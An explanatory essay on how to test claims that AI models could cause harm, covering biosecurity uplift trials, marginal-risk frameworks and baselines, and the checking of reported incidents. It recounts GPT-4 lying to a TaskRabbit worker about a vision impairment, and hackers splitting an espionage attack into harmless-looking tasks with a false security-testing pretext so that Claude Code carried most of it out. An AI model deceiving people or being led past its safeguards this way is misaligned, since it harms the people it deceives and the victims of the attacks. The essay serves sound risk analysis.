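# Testing claims that an AI model could cause harm: concrete examples, capability arguments and the limits of each

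## Two ways of arguing that an AI model could cause harm

A claim that an AI model could cause harm usually starts from something the model can do. For example, someone might argue that a model could help make a biological weapon because it answers hard questions about viruses, or that it could help someone break into a hospital's computers because it finds flaws in software. Governments, AI companies and researchers use such claims to decide whether to release a model, which questions it should refuse and what the law should require. People who reject these claims tend to argue in a similar way, from something the model cannot do. In both cases there are steps between the ability and the harm, and testing the claim means finding out how many of those steps anyone has examined.

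### Models, agents and the terms of the argument

Most of these claims concern language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text and produces text in reply, and many current ones also handle images. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, using an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters, or weights) to reduce its mistakes. They then train it further to prepare it for use, for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Because a model's abilities come from training rather than from instructions written by hand, developers cannot determine them from its design and have to rely on tests, which can miss some of them.

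A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were frontier models in the summer of 2025, but newer models have since overtaken them, so tests from that summer were not run on today's frontier models.

Many developers keep their models on their own computers and sell access, which lets them watch for misuse and withdraw a model if something goes wrong. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with contributions from more than 100 experts, points out that the developer cannot recall such a model, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run it where nobody is monitoring them.

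An AI agent combines a model with tools, such as a web browser, control of a computer and a memory, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. A person still has to act on a chatbot's dangerous answer, but an agent can take some of the steps itself. A claim that an agent could cause harm may therefore not need to assume that a person intends harm.

A *capability* is something a model can do under stated conditions, such as answering laboratory questions or finding software flaws. The conditions matter because a model may succeed at a task only with its safeguards off or with an expert asking the questions. A *harm claim* is a claim that a particular model, used by particular people or acting on its own, could cause a particular harm, so "AI is dangerous" is too vague to count.

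A *capability argument* infers a harm, or its absence, from what a model can or cannot do, without an observed instance of the harm or of the steps between the capability and the harm. A *checkable example* is a reported case, test or trial described in enough detail for an outsider to find out whether it happened and what it shows. A single sentence often contains both. For instance, a model's score on a published virology test is a checkable example of a capability, but a claim that cites the score and adds "so a novice could use it to make a virus" is a capability argument. Real data at the start of a harm claim do not make the rest of it concrete, so it helps to check which part of the claim the data are about.

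### One question, argued both ways

People who argue that a language model could enable someone with no laboratory training to make a virus often start with the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix failed experiments, on which o3 outperformed 94% of experts. They reason that experts spend years learning to do this, that the model does it better, and that anyone can use the model, so anyone now has a skill that used to take years to learn.

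The conclusion may be false even if every premise is true, because the novice has to do several things that the test did not involve. The novice must notice that something has gone wrong, describe it in terms the model can work with, and catch the model's wrong answers. The novice must also find equipment and materials and do the physical work. Developers who publish scores on the test sometimes acknowledge this limit. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a recent model, ranks the model among the best on the test but adds that the test measures knowledge relevant to risk rather than the ability to carry out misuse from end to end.

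Novices fail to draw out some of a model's ability even on tasks that involve no lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. Those with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, but the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. On the virology test, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices with models scored 28% and the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%, though part of that gap may come from comparing older models with newer ones.

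The other way of arguing is to put novices in a laboratory and count how many succeed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people over eight weeks on tasks that stood in for making a virus. Of the 77 participants with language models, 4 finished the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares this with the computer-based result and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

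Critics can object that the laboratory trial was too small, tested the wrong tasks or used models that are now old, and another trial could answer those objections. Someone who doubts the inference from the test score to the virus has no comparable details to examine, because nobody has observed the steps in between.

Counting the people who succeed in a trial doesn't directly measure harm either. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and divided the job into separate tasks, so participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project. It is also unclear how a gain in laboratory performance would translate into attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold gain from models, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double.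 Concluding from the trial that "chatbots pose no biological risk" is also a capability argument, though it starts from better evidence.

### "It is only text"

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* recounts that early sceptics thought a language model could offer a would-be attacker nothing that a search engine did not. AI companies still use a version of this argument. In April 2026, a group of biosecurity experts told the New York Times that chatbots had given them detailed information on obtaining, modifying and releasing pathogens. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, while acknowledging that risks remain. Neither the experts' transcripts nor the public availability of the information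 in them shows whether a person with the transcripts would get further than a person with a search engine, which is the point in dispute.

A more serious reassurance is that a chatbot produces only text, and nobody learns laboratory skill from text. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley bases a careful version of this argument on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire through practice and cannot fully put into words. Her best evidence is a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which received extensive protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon. The whole effort took five years, and the plant's staff could not make the weapon until scientists from the institute that had designed it came to work beside them.

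Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue the opposite, that trust in tacit knowledge creates a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who completed complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive.

Both cases are real, but neither involves a language model or a novice trying to make a virus. The Soviet staff had documents and could not ask them follow-up questions. The Norwegian was doing chemistry, which does not require keeping anything alive. Applying either case to a person with a chatbot requires a chain of inference, which makes the argument that "it is only text" as abstract as the warnings it is meant to rebut.

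The claim about text can at least be tested, and the laboratory trial tested part of it. Growing cells was the task beginners should have failed, since it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues found that more than half of the participants with only the internet succeeded. But these participants had video as well as text, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so the result is little evidence that written instructions are enough.

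*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' conversations and finds that the models frequently gave wrong advice, including on steps done entirely at a computer. The trial's result had looked like proof that people cannot learn hands-on work from text, but it was partly due to bad advice. The finding also gives some support to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that novices cannot tell good guidance from bad. But the models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that future trials could find more benefit. That seems plausible given how the models have improved, but it remains a capability argument until somebody runs the trial.

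Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object to the term "tacit knowledge" because it lumps skills that a beginner can learn in days or weeks, such as measuring small volumes of liquid, together with expert judgement that takes years. Their objection is useful because it replaces a broad reassurance with narrower questions about which skills a particular harm requires and how long a person needs to learn them without a teacher. Some of their evidence on the second question is weak. They cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine that American institutions awarded in 2022, but those students had instructors.

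### False alarms and missed harms

Someone judging a claim that a model could cause harm can err by accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Philosophers of science call the risk of such mistakes inductive risk. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a study of what scores on machine-learning tests can justify, applies the idea to those scores. It argues that mistakes in either direction have harmful consequences, and that weighing these against each other takes a value judgement. Two people who agree on every number in a trial can therefore still disagree about what to do.

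False alarms waste money and hinder useful work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that exaggerated fears of new technology lead to expensive and ineffective programmes, including several biosecurity projects that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, and can limit tools that medicine and industry need. False alarms can also cause small, daily disruptions. Anthropic added automated filters to its model Fable 5 to detect risky biology requests, but they also caught many harmless ones, which went to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the company expected to frustrate legitimate biologists and went ahead because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, although it was uncertain whether such misuse would occur.

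If an assessment misses a harm that a model could cause, that harm can occur before anyone corrects the mistake. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people, and that if they gain an easy way to kill millions, one of them will eventually use it. Correcting the assessment afterward would not reverse the deaths, and if the model is open-weight, it could not be withdrawn.

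The larger possible loss should not always take priority. Anyone can imagine a catastrophe of any size, so if size settled the matter, no alarming claim would ever need evidence. Evidence is needed to judge how likely the harm is, but waiting for it can also be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting until the harm may have happened. Asking for concrete examples guards against false alarms, but if people ask for them only when a claim is alarming and accept reassuring claims without them, they make missed harms more likely.

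### What each kind of evidence can settle

Several kinds of evidence bear on a harm claim, and they answer different questions.

- Reported cases, such as an account of a cyberattack in which the attacker used a model, can establish that a harm has happened at least once and what the model contributed.
- A capability test shows whether a model can do a set task under the conditions of the test.
- Trials with people measure how much better a particular group does a particular task with the model than without it.
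- Estimating the whole path to harm, from the actor's first step to the last, shows which steps the conclusion depends on most, although the total is no better than the figures that go into it.
- In a staged demonstration, researchers place a model in a constructed situation to see whether it will misbehave, and a positive result proves that the behaviour is possible without showing how often it would occur elsewhere.
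- The record of past claims tells us how often earlier warnings and reassurances of the same type came true, and so how much trust a new one deserves before anyone has tested it.

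## Stating a harm claim so that it can be checked

People who disagree about whether a model "could help make a bioweapon" often have different situations in mind. One may be picturing a student working alone, and the other a government programme that already employs virologists. A trial with students is good evidence about the student but almost none about the programme, so both could read the same result and still disagree. AI developers are often no more precise. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature and concludes that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

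### What a testable claim specifies

A stranger who reads a harm claim should be able to work out what test to run. For a claim about misuse, that takes seven pieces of information:

- who the actor is, and what skills, money, equipment and helpers this actor already has
- what harm would follow, and how large it would be
- which bottleneck the model would remove, since help with one step achieves little if the actor is stuck at another
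- the baseline, meaning what the same actor could do without the model
- which version of the model the actor has, with which tools and safeguards
- the period that the claim covers
- what observation would count against the claim.

The last item is easy to leave out because a claim that uses the word "could" sounds complete without it. No result can disprove such a claim, since a model that didn't help in one trial might help in the next. Replacing "could" with a rate or a difference, such as "twice as many people would finish", makes the claim possible to disprove.

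It also matters whether these details are set before testing. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) set theirs beforehand in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, which tested whether a model helped non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. For the biological part, a non-expert was someone who had passed at least one relevant college-level course but had not finished a degree in the subject. The attacks had to aim at 100 or more casualties. The comparison group had an ordinary search engine, and the model's help counted only if it was both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

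Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. They sometimes rated model-assisted plans as equal to expert instruction, but the study confirmed a material gain only for radiological attacks. If the researchers had chosen their criterion afterwards, they could have presented the same data as alarming in every domain or reassuring in most.

### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most influential procedure for comparing a model with a baseline. The procedure is designed for open-weight models, but most of it applies to any model. Its six steps are easiest to follow in one of the paper's examples, sexual images altered to show a real person without their consent.

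The analyst first identifies the threat, including who would misuse the model and how. For fake sexualised images, it is mostly individuals and online groups, who target public figures and people they know. The analyst then establishes how much of the harm already happens without open models. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. The third step is to examine existing defences, such as a non-profit that coordinates the removal of known images across platforms.

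The analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the risk only at the fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues found that they did, because people without editing skills could now use models adapted to depict a particular person, and several real incidents had followed. The fifth step is to judge how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. These models run on ordinary phones and laptops, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading, although platforms can still act against the images. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions, such as the assumption that people will keep misusing the models already released even if later ones are safer. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was considerable.

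They reached the opposite conclusion about automated discovery of software flaws. Attackers already had automated tools for this, there was no known case of malicious users succeeding with open models, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws. To reach their low estimate, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

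That verdict dates from February 2024, and applying it to the models of 2026 would require repeating the analysis. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an August 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, describes how OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw during an internal test and broke into another company's systems. Those were not open-weight models, but NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report from a US government agency, predicts that open models will show similar abilities to the leading closed ones within months or years.

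Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework to seven published studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and judged six of them incomplete. The studies on disinformation, biosecurity, cyberattacks and targeted email scams offered no evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues point out that these gaps do not make the studies wrong, but on their own the studies cannot show that open models have made society less safe. The studies also covered different steps of the framework and made different assumptions, which helps explain why the debate had been so heated.

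The framework's designers acknowledge its limits. It does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks, so it cannot settle whether to release the model. It also covers only risks that somebody has already thought of.

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft voluntary guidance from the US standards agency, also recommends comparing a model with the tools attackers already have. It breaks down the path to harm more finely, advising developers to list every task the actor must complete and note which ones the model makes easier, because often only some are. NIST also separates technical barriers from operational ones, such as obtaining equipment, and from motivational ones. A test of skill would miss the motivational barriers, which a model might lower by making a daunting project look manageable, leading more people to try it.

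CSIS starts from the actor instead. Its guide compares the harmful outcome to a gate and the actor's resources to a ladder, to which AI may add rungs. The gate's height represents how hard the outcome is to reach, not how bad it would be. The largest benefit a model provides may therefore not be the most dangerous one. A novice could gain a great deal from a model and still be far from able to cause the harm, while an expert who lacked only one skill could manage it with a little help. The comparison fits probability less well, because a real actor may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Kapoor and colleagues consider the risk to society as a whole, which also depends on how many people try to cause the harm and how well others defend against it.

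### Two claims rewritten

With these details filled in, "this model could help make a bioweapon" might become the following, where Model M is an imaginary open-weight model:

> During 2027, people who download Model M and remove its safeguards will be much more likely to complete the laboratory work needed to make a virus capable of killing at least 100 people. This claim covers people who have taken one college biology course and work alone in a basic laboratory. In a trial with a harmless stand-in, at least 20% of them would finish within eight weeks, compared with about 7% of similar people who have only a search engine. The claim would be wrong if a trial large enough to detect that gap found none.

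The 7% is roughly what Hong and colleagues observed among participants who had only the internet. The 20% is invented, and anyone making the claim seriously would have to choose a figure they were willing to defend.

The most important detail to specify in this claim is the bottleneck, the step that the model would help someone get past. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for producing a virus as people who had only the internet. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit. So the original claim that a model "could help" is well supported if it means help with writing a plan, but much less so if it means help with carrying one out.

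The rewritten claim is narrower than the original. It leaves out obtaining materials, avoiding detection and releasing the virus, which an estimate of the whole path to harm would have to include. It also leaves out trained scientists with their own laboratories. Covering them would require a separate claim and trial.

"This model could swing an election" is harder to rewrite, because "swing" might mean changing some opinions, changing some votes or changing who wins. Taking it in the last sense gives:

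> A campaign group with $5 million and no large following will use Model M, with its normal safeguards, to hold political conversations with voters in the eight weeks before a national election in 2027. This will change the winner of a contest decided by one percentage point, compared with what would happen if the group spent the same money on messages written by people. The claim would be wrong if a randomised trial and the group's own records showed that the conversations changed too few votes or reached too few voters.

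Overturning a lead of one percentage point requires slightly more than 0.5% of voters to switch sides, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. If, for every 100 people reached, the conversations win over 2 who would not have switched after reading the human-written messages, the group would need to reach more than a quarter of all voters to overturn that lead.

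An experiment on how persuasive the model is would measure only the first of those numbers. The second may well be what limits the harm because, as CSIS points out, AI can produce propaganda without providing an audience that trusts it. Past elections offer some evidence on whether earlier warnings of this kind came true.

Some harm claims do not fit this pattern because the model itself is the actor. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical rates and past incidents to estimate the risk that would exist without language models, but notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no such baseline. Someone making such a claim can still specify what access the model would have, who would supervise it and what behaviour would count against the claim.

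### Choosing the baseline

Of the seven details, changing the baseline can most easily reverse a conclusion, even when the facts about the model stay the same. Evaluators often neglect it. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools and rival models.

Comparing people who have the model with people who have only the internet shows how much language models have changed what people can do. Gupta and colleagues chose this internet-only baseline, which has the advantage of staying fairly stable as models improve. But it no longer describes a realistic alternative, because someone denied access by one developer can now use another model. It is also becoming harder to maintain because search engines now offer AI-written answers.

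A developer might instead compare a new model with its own older one. This takes little extra work, since the developer already has the older model and its scores. The comparison measures what the upgrade adds, but not how much help the older model was already giving.

The third common baseline is a rival's open-weight model. This suits a decision about release, because people will have the rival's model whatever the developer decides. The rival's model must be a real substitute, though, and a closed model is not equivalent to an open one even if it scores the same, because its developer keeps control of it.

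Reflection, the company that makes Beam, chose comparable open-weight models as its baseline. It rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam does not materially worsen the threat relative to those models. One of its tests covered laboratory knowledge about human pathogens that could be used as weapons. Beam scored 61%, the highest of the 13 models Reflection compared, but the next best scored 60.7%, so by this measure Beam added almost nothing to what anyone could already download. Comparing Beam with experts gives a different picture. A score of 31% on the same test is enough to beat the median expert answering questions in their own field, and Beam and the models close behind it scored nearly double that.

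Reflection also ran a small trial. Twenty people with no background in science or technology had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival's open-weight model. An expert graded each plan on 14 points. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi K3 group 6.6, a difference in Beam's favour that came mostly from one Kimi K3 user who scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would have been about 1.1. Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and concludes that neither model materially helps novices.

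The trial was not designed to support that conclusion, because nobody in it worked without a model. Still, since nobody can score below zero, Beam cannot have raised the average of these ten people by more than 0.4 points, whatever they would have scored alone.

The interpretation of Kimi K3's results depends largely on the participant who scored 56. This person may have been unusually able and might have done as well with a search engine, or Kimi K3 may have given the kind of help that people worry about. Rare results like this matter when a harm needs only one successful attacker, and a median of zero doesn't show them. A group with only a search engine would have given some indication of how often such scores occur without a model, though ten people would have been too few to settle the question.

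The finding that Beam helped no more than Kimi K3 is therefore only as reassuring as the evidence about Kimi K3. NIST's guidance likewise treats comparisons between models as useful evidence about misuse when combined with other evidence about how dangerous the comparison model is. Reflection's result also does not apply to the non-experts in the study by Gupta and colleagues, because those participants had to have studied some of the relevant science.

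### When every release adds only a little

If developers compare each new model only with the models already available, the total risk can grow a lot even if each release adds little. Suppose a rule allows any release that raises the yearly chance of some harm by no more than 10% compared with the best available model. Each model that passes becomes the baseline for the next. If every release raises the chance by the full 10%, the chance is 2.6 times its original level after ten releases and 6.7 times after twenty.

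The numbers are made up, but this kind of compounding is why *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk. The objection is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them if the comparison turns out to be wrong. Competition makes the problem worse because developers can use one another's models as baselines. Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3, and the next developer can compare its model with Beam.

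Rules based on a model's distance from the frontier have a similar weakness. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes lighter checks for open models that are much less capable than the best closed ones. As closed models improve, increasingly capable open models will qualify for the lighter checks.

Defenders of the rival baseline reply that it fits the decision the developer faces. If people can already download an equally capable model, withholding the new one prevents very little, and refusing the tenth release does not undo the previous nine. This is a sound reason to allow a particular release when the two models really are equivalent, but it does not answer the objection, because it does not show that the total risk is acceptable.

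Answering the objection requires a limit that stays the same from one release to the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier edition of the review by Bengio and colleagues, calls the gradual build-up a "boiling frog" scenario and argues that companies or regulators must first decide how much risk is tolerable, then judge each addition against that. If the limit in the example above were twice the original risk, the eighth release would exceed it, even though it raised the risk by the same 10% as the others. Developers could also track the total by including a group without any language model in every trial, alongside the group that has a rival's model.

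Setting such a limit is much easier than knowing when a model has crossed it. NTIA considers even marginal risk extremely difficult to quantify, and recommends that the government watch for early warning signs, including what the leading closed models can do. If the open models already in circulation exceed the limit, blocking the next one would not bring the risk back down, so governments would have to rely on protections outside the models, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

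## Checking reported cases of harm

Once a harm claim is specific enough to test, the natural next step is to look for a case in which the harm has already happened, since a real case shows that the harm is possible. But stories about AI change as people repeat them. Often within a day or two, people describe a thought experiment as a test or an attempted break-in as a successful one.

Six questions, asked in this order, catch most of the problems:

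1. Who gave the first-hand account, and what exactly did they report?
2. Which steps did the model take, and which did people take?
3. Was the event real, did researchers stage it, or did somebody imagine it?
4. Would it have happened without the model?
5. How many attempts, users or similar events does the case come from?
6. Who chose to report it, and what did they stand to gain?

The first-hand account comes first because it often answers several of the other questions. It can also end the inquiry early.

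### Stories that shrank when checked

In June 2023, a story spread that an AI-controlled US Air Force drone had killed its operator in a simulation. It came from a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference. Willison (2023) preserved the wording of the society's summary, which described a "simulated test". According to the summary, the drone had learned in training that destroying missile sites was the preferred result, so it attacked the operator who kept refusing it permission to fire.

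People who traced the story back to the society's website would still have believed it, because the summary described the test as real. They needed an account from someone who had run the test, and there was no such person. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) reports that the society added a notice that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force also denied running any such simulation. Its denial alone would be weak evidence, since the Air Force had an interest in making it and Full Fact could not verify which simulations the military had run. But the story had rested on Hamilton's account, which he withdrew.

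Hamilton added that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He may be right, but that is a capability argument, and people had been repeating it as a checkable example.

A research prototype can also be mistaken for an attack. Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project* reports that the security company ESET thought it had found criminals using a new kind of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. This version used a language model to write parts of its own code. University researchers had built it as a prototype, so it was evidence that such software is possible, but not that criminals were using it. Occasionally a test does become a real incident, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test in July 2026.

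In a well-known story about OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, the model hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots) and lied about why it needed help. OpenAI at first published only an outline of the experiment, and Vice pointed out at the time that some details were unclear. The evaluators, ARC Evals, later published an edited transcript, *The TaskRabbit example*, which lets readers separate what the model did from what the evaluators did.

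The researchers told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a false name, a debit card and an account on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. A researcher operated the web browser, following the model's typed commands. When a CAPTCHA appeared during login, the model planned to hand the puzzle to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced that plan with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs.

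The worker then asked, half joking, whether he was talking to a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse, and it told him it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the puzzle, but his answer arrived too late and the model never logged in.

GPT-4 did not come up with the idea of hiring someone, although the popular version of the story suggests it did. The account of the lie is accurate, because no researcher wrote that step. However, ARC Evals removed the exact wording of its prompts from the transcript, so outsiders cannot rule out that they encouraged the model to hide what it was. Still, a model deceived a real person to try to get a task done, which is worth knowing even though the task failed. ARC Evals was also open about the help it gave the model, which it intended as a way to explore abilities just beyond those of models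 at the time.

### The 80% of ransomware attacks

A statistic can be exaggerated as it is repeated, even if it seems safer than an anecdote because it appears to sum up many cases. In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from MIT's business school (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), attributed 2,272 of 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks (80.83%) to groups that used AI. By September, this claim about the groups had become a claim about the attacks themselves, when Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, on a security news site, that AI had powered all 2,272.

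Siegel and colleagues labelled eight criminal groups as AI users and counted all their attacks, without examining whether AI played a part in each one. This way, a group that once used a chatbot to polish an email would have all its attacks counted as AI-enabled. The evidence for some labels was also poor. For Akira, a group with 314 attacks in 2024, the paper cites a web page with the phrase "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025" in its title. The paper also describes WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered, although both date from 2017 and spread by ordinary automatic copying.

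The paper presents the denominator, 2,811, as the total number of recorded ransomware attacks, but that number is exactly the sum of the 2024 figures the paper lists for ten prominent groups. The 80.83% therefore appears to be the share of those ten groups' attacks that eight of them carried out, so it is not evidence about ransomware in general.

TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after security researchers ridiculed it. One of them, Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the ransomware groups, said it was untrue that almost all the major ones used AI. Michael Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing and that people should find a way to measure it. This is a much weaker claim, and the paper's figures do not support the increase either, because they do not separate attacks that involved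 AI from those that did not.

Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company, and the paper urges organisations to adopt AI-powered defences. That commercial interest is a good reason to check how the authors arrived at their number before repeating it, though the number could still be correct.

Beaumont's own position needs checking too. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as saying that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing", because the companies that investigate break-ins find that attackers still get in through stolen passwords and devices with known flaws. That is good evidence about how attackers get in, but it does not show whether AI helped them steal the password or write the software they used afterwards. With the paper withdrawn, the share of ransomware attacks that involve AI is unknown, and it may not be zero.

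### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a much stronger case. The company had found a group of hackers using Claude to break into computer systems and believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored them. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful.

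The hackers had built a program that divided each attack into small tasks and passed them to copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each task looked harmless by itself. The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, searched for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by how valuable it might be to a spy.

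Even this well-documented account became distorted. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* is mostly a careful correction of the hype, but it opens by stating that the group breached at least 30 organisations, when that was the number it had targeted. Anthropic's own online summary first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that December, Representative Josh Brecheen said the attack showed that such campaigns could run with "little to no human interaction". Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, wrote in his testimony to the same hearing that the attack had still required a human operator.

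#### How much of it was Claude

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to exploit a weakness or which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

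The percentage covers only the work done during the attacks, and it does not show how difficult each part of that work was. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the framework beforehand, which people did. Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its results.

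Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. A government with plenty of hackers could presumably have found ten more people, so the model may mainly have saved labour and let a small staff attack more targets at once. Nobody outside the group knows how many organisations it would have attacked without Claude. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ones standard tools could have done anyway.

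The case does not support Anthropic's further conclusion that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks like this, because these hackers were well resourced, built the difficult part themselves and had to catch Claude's false results. Anthropic's evidence for that conclusion is a capability argument.

#### What outsiders could not check

Reports on computer break-ins usually include indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that other organisations can look for in their own records. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that Anthropic published none, so potential victims could not find out whether the same group had attacked them. SC Media notes that major disclosures also tend to come with third-party confirmation and statements from government agencies,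 although these can take time.

Anthropic did not name the victims. According to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), the company also did not say how it noticed the attack or identified the hackers, and China rejected the accusation.

Anthropic later answered some of these questions. Klein said that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. He based the link to China partly on overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known Chinese groups, and partly on the hackers' working hours, which were mostly nine to six with no weekends. Graham told the U.S. House of Representatives that one of Anthropic's automated detection systems had prompted the investigation. These details make the account more believable, but they all come from Anthropic.

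Additional articles about a case don't strengthen the evidence if they all rely on the same investigation. Much of the apparent confirmation of the campaign Anthropic reported relies on Anthropic's own evidence. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, describes the campaign as a "qualitative change", but its footnotes on the case lead back to Anthropic's report. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) covers further cases in which people often supervised the attack and left most of the hands-on work to AI, but the evidence again comes from Anthropic.

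Beaumont objected that the attack used only off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. Graham agreed that none were fundamentally new, so the objection challenges the case's importance more than its truth. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at the technology company Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely watched American model when they could have used a private one, and suggested that they wanted to be noticed. Murray found the claims unsurprising because many of the tasks in a break-in resemble the programming that Claude Code does every day. That counts slightly in Anthropic's favour, since an unsurprising claim needs less evidence.

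Anthropic has mixed motives. It sells AI to security teams, and its report advises them to use more of it. But the report also reveals that hackers fooled the company's main product, and it includes failures that make the attack look less impressive. A company that wanted only to advertise its model's power could have left those out. The basic account is probably true, but the attribution to China and the exact division of labour rest on evidence that the public has not seen.

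#### What one case proves

If the account is right, by September 2025 a skilled group could use a commercial AI model to carry out much of a real break-in. One case is enough to show that this was possible.

One discovered campaign doesn't show how common such campaigns are. Anthropic can see only the misuse of Claude that its systems detect, so there might have been two campaigns or fifty. The severity is also hard to judge, because the public does not know who the victims were or how the loss affected them. Graham called the campaign "one data point on a trendline", which is fair if there is other evidence for the trend.

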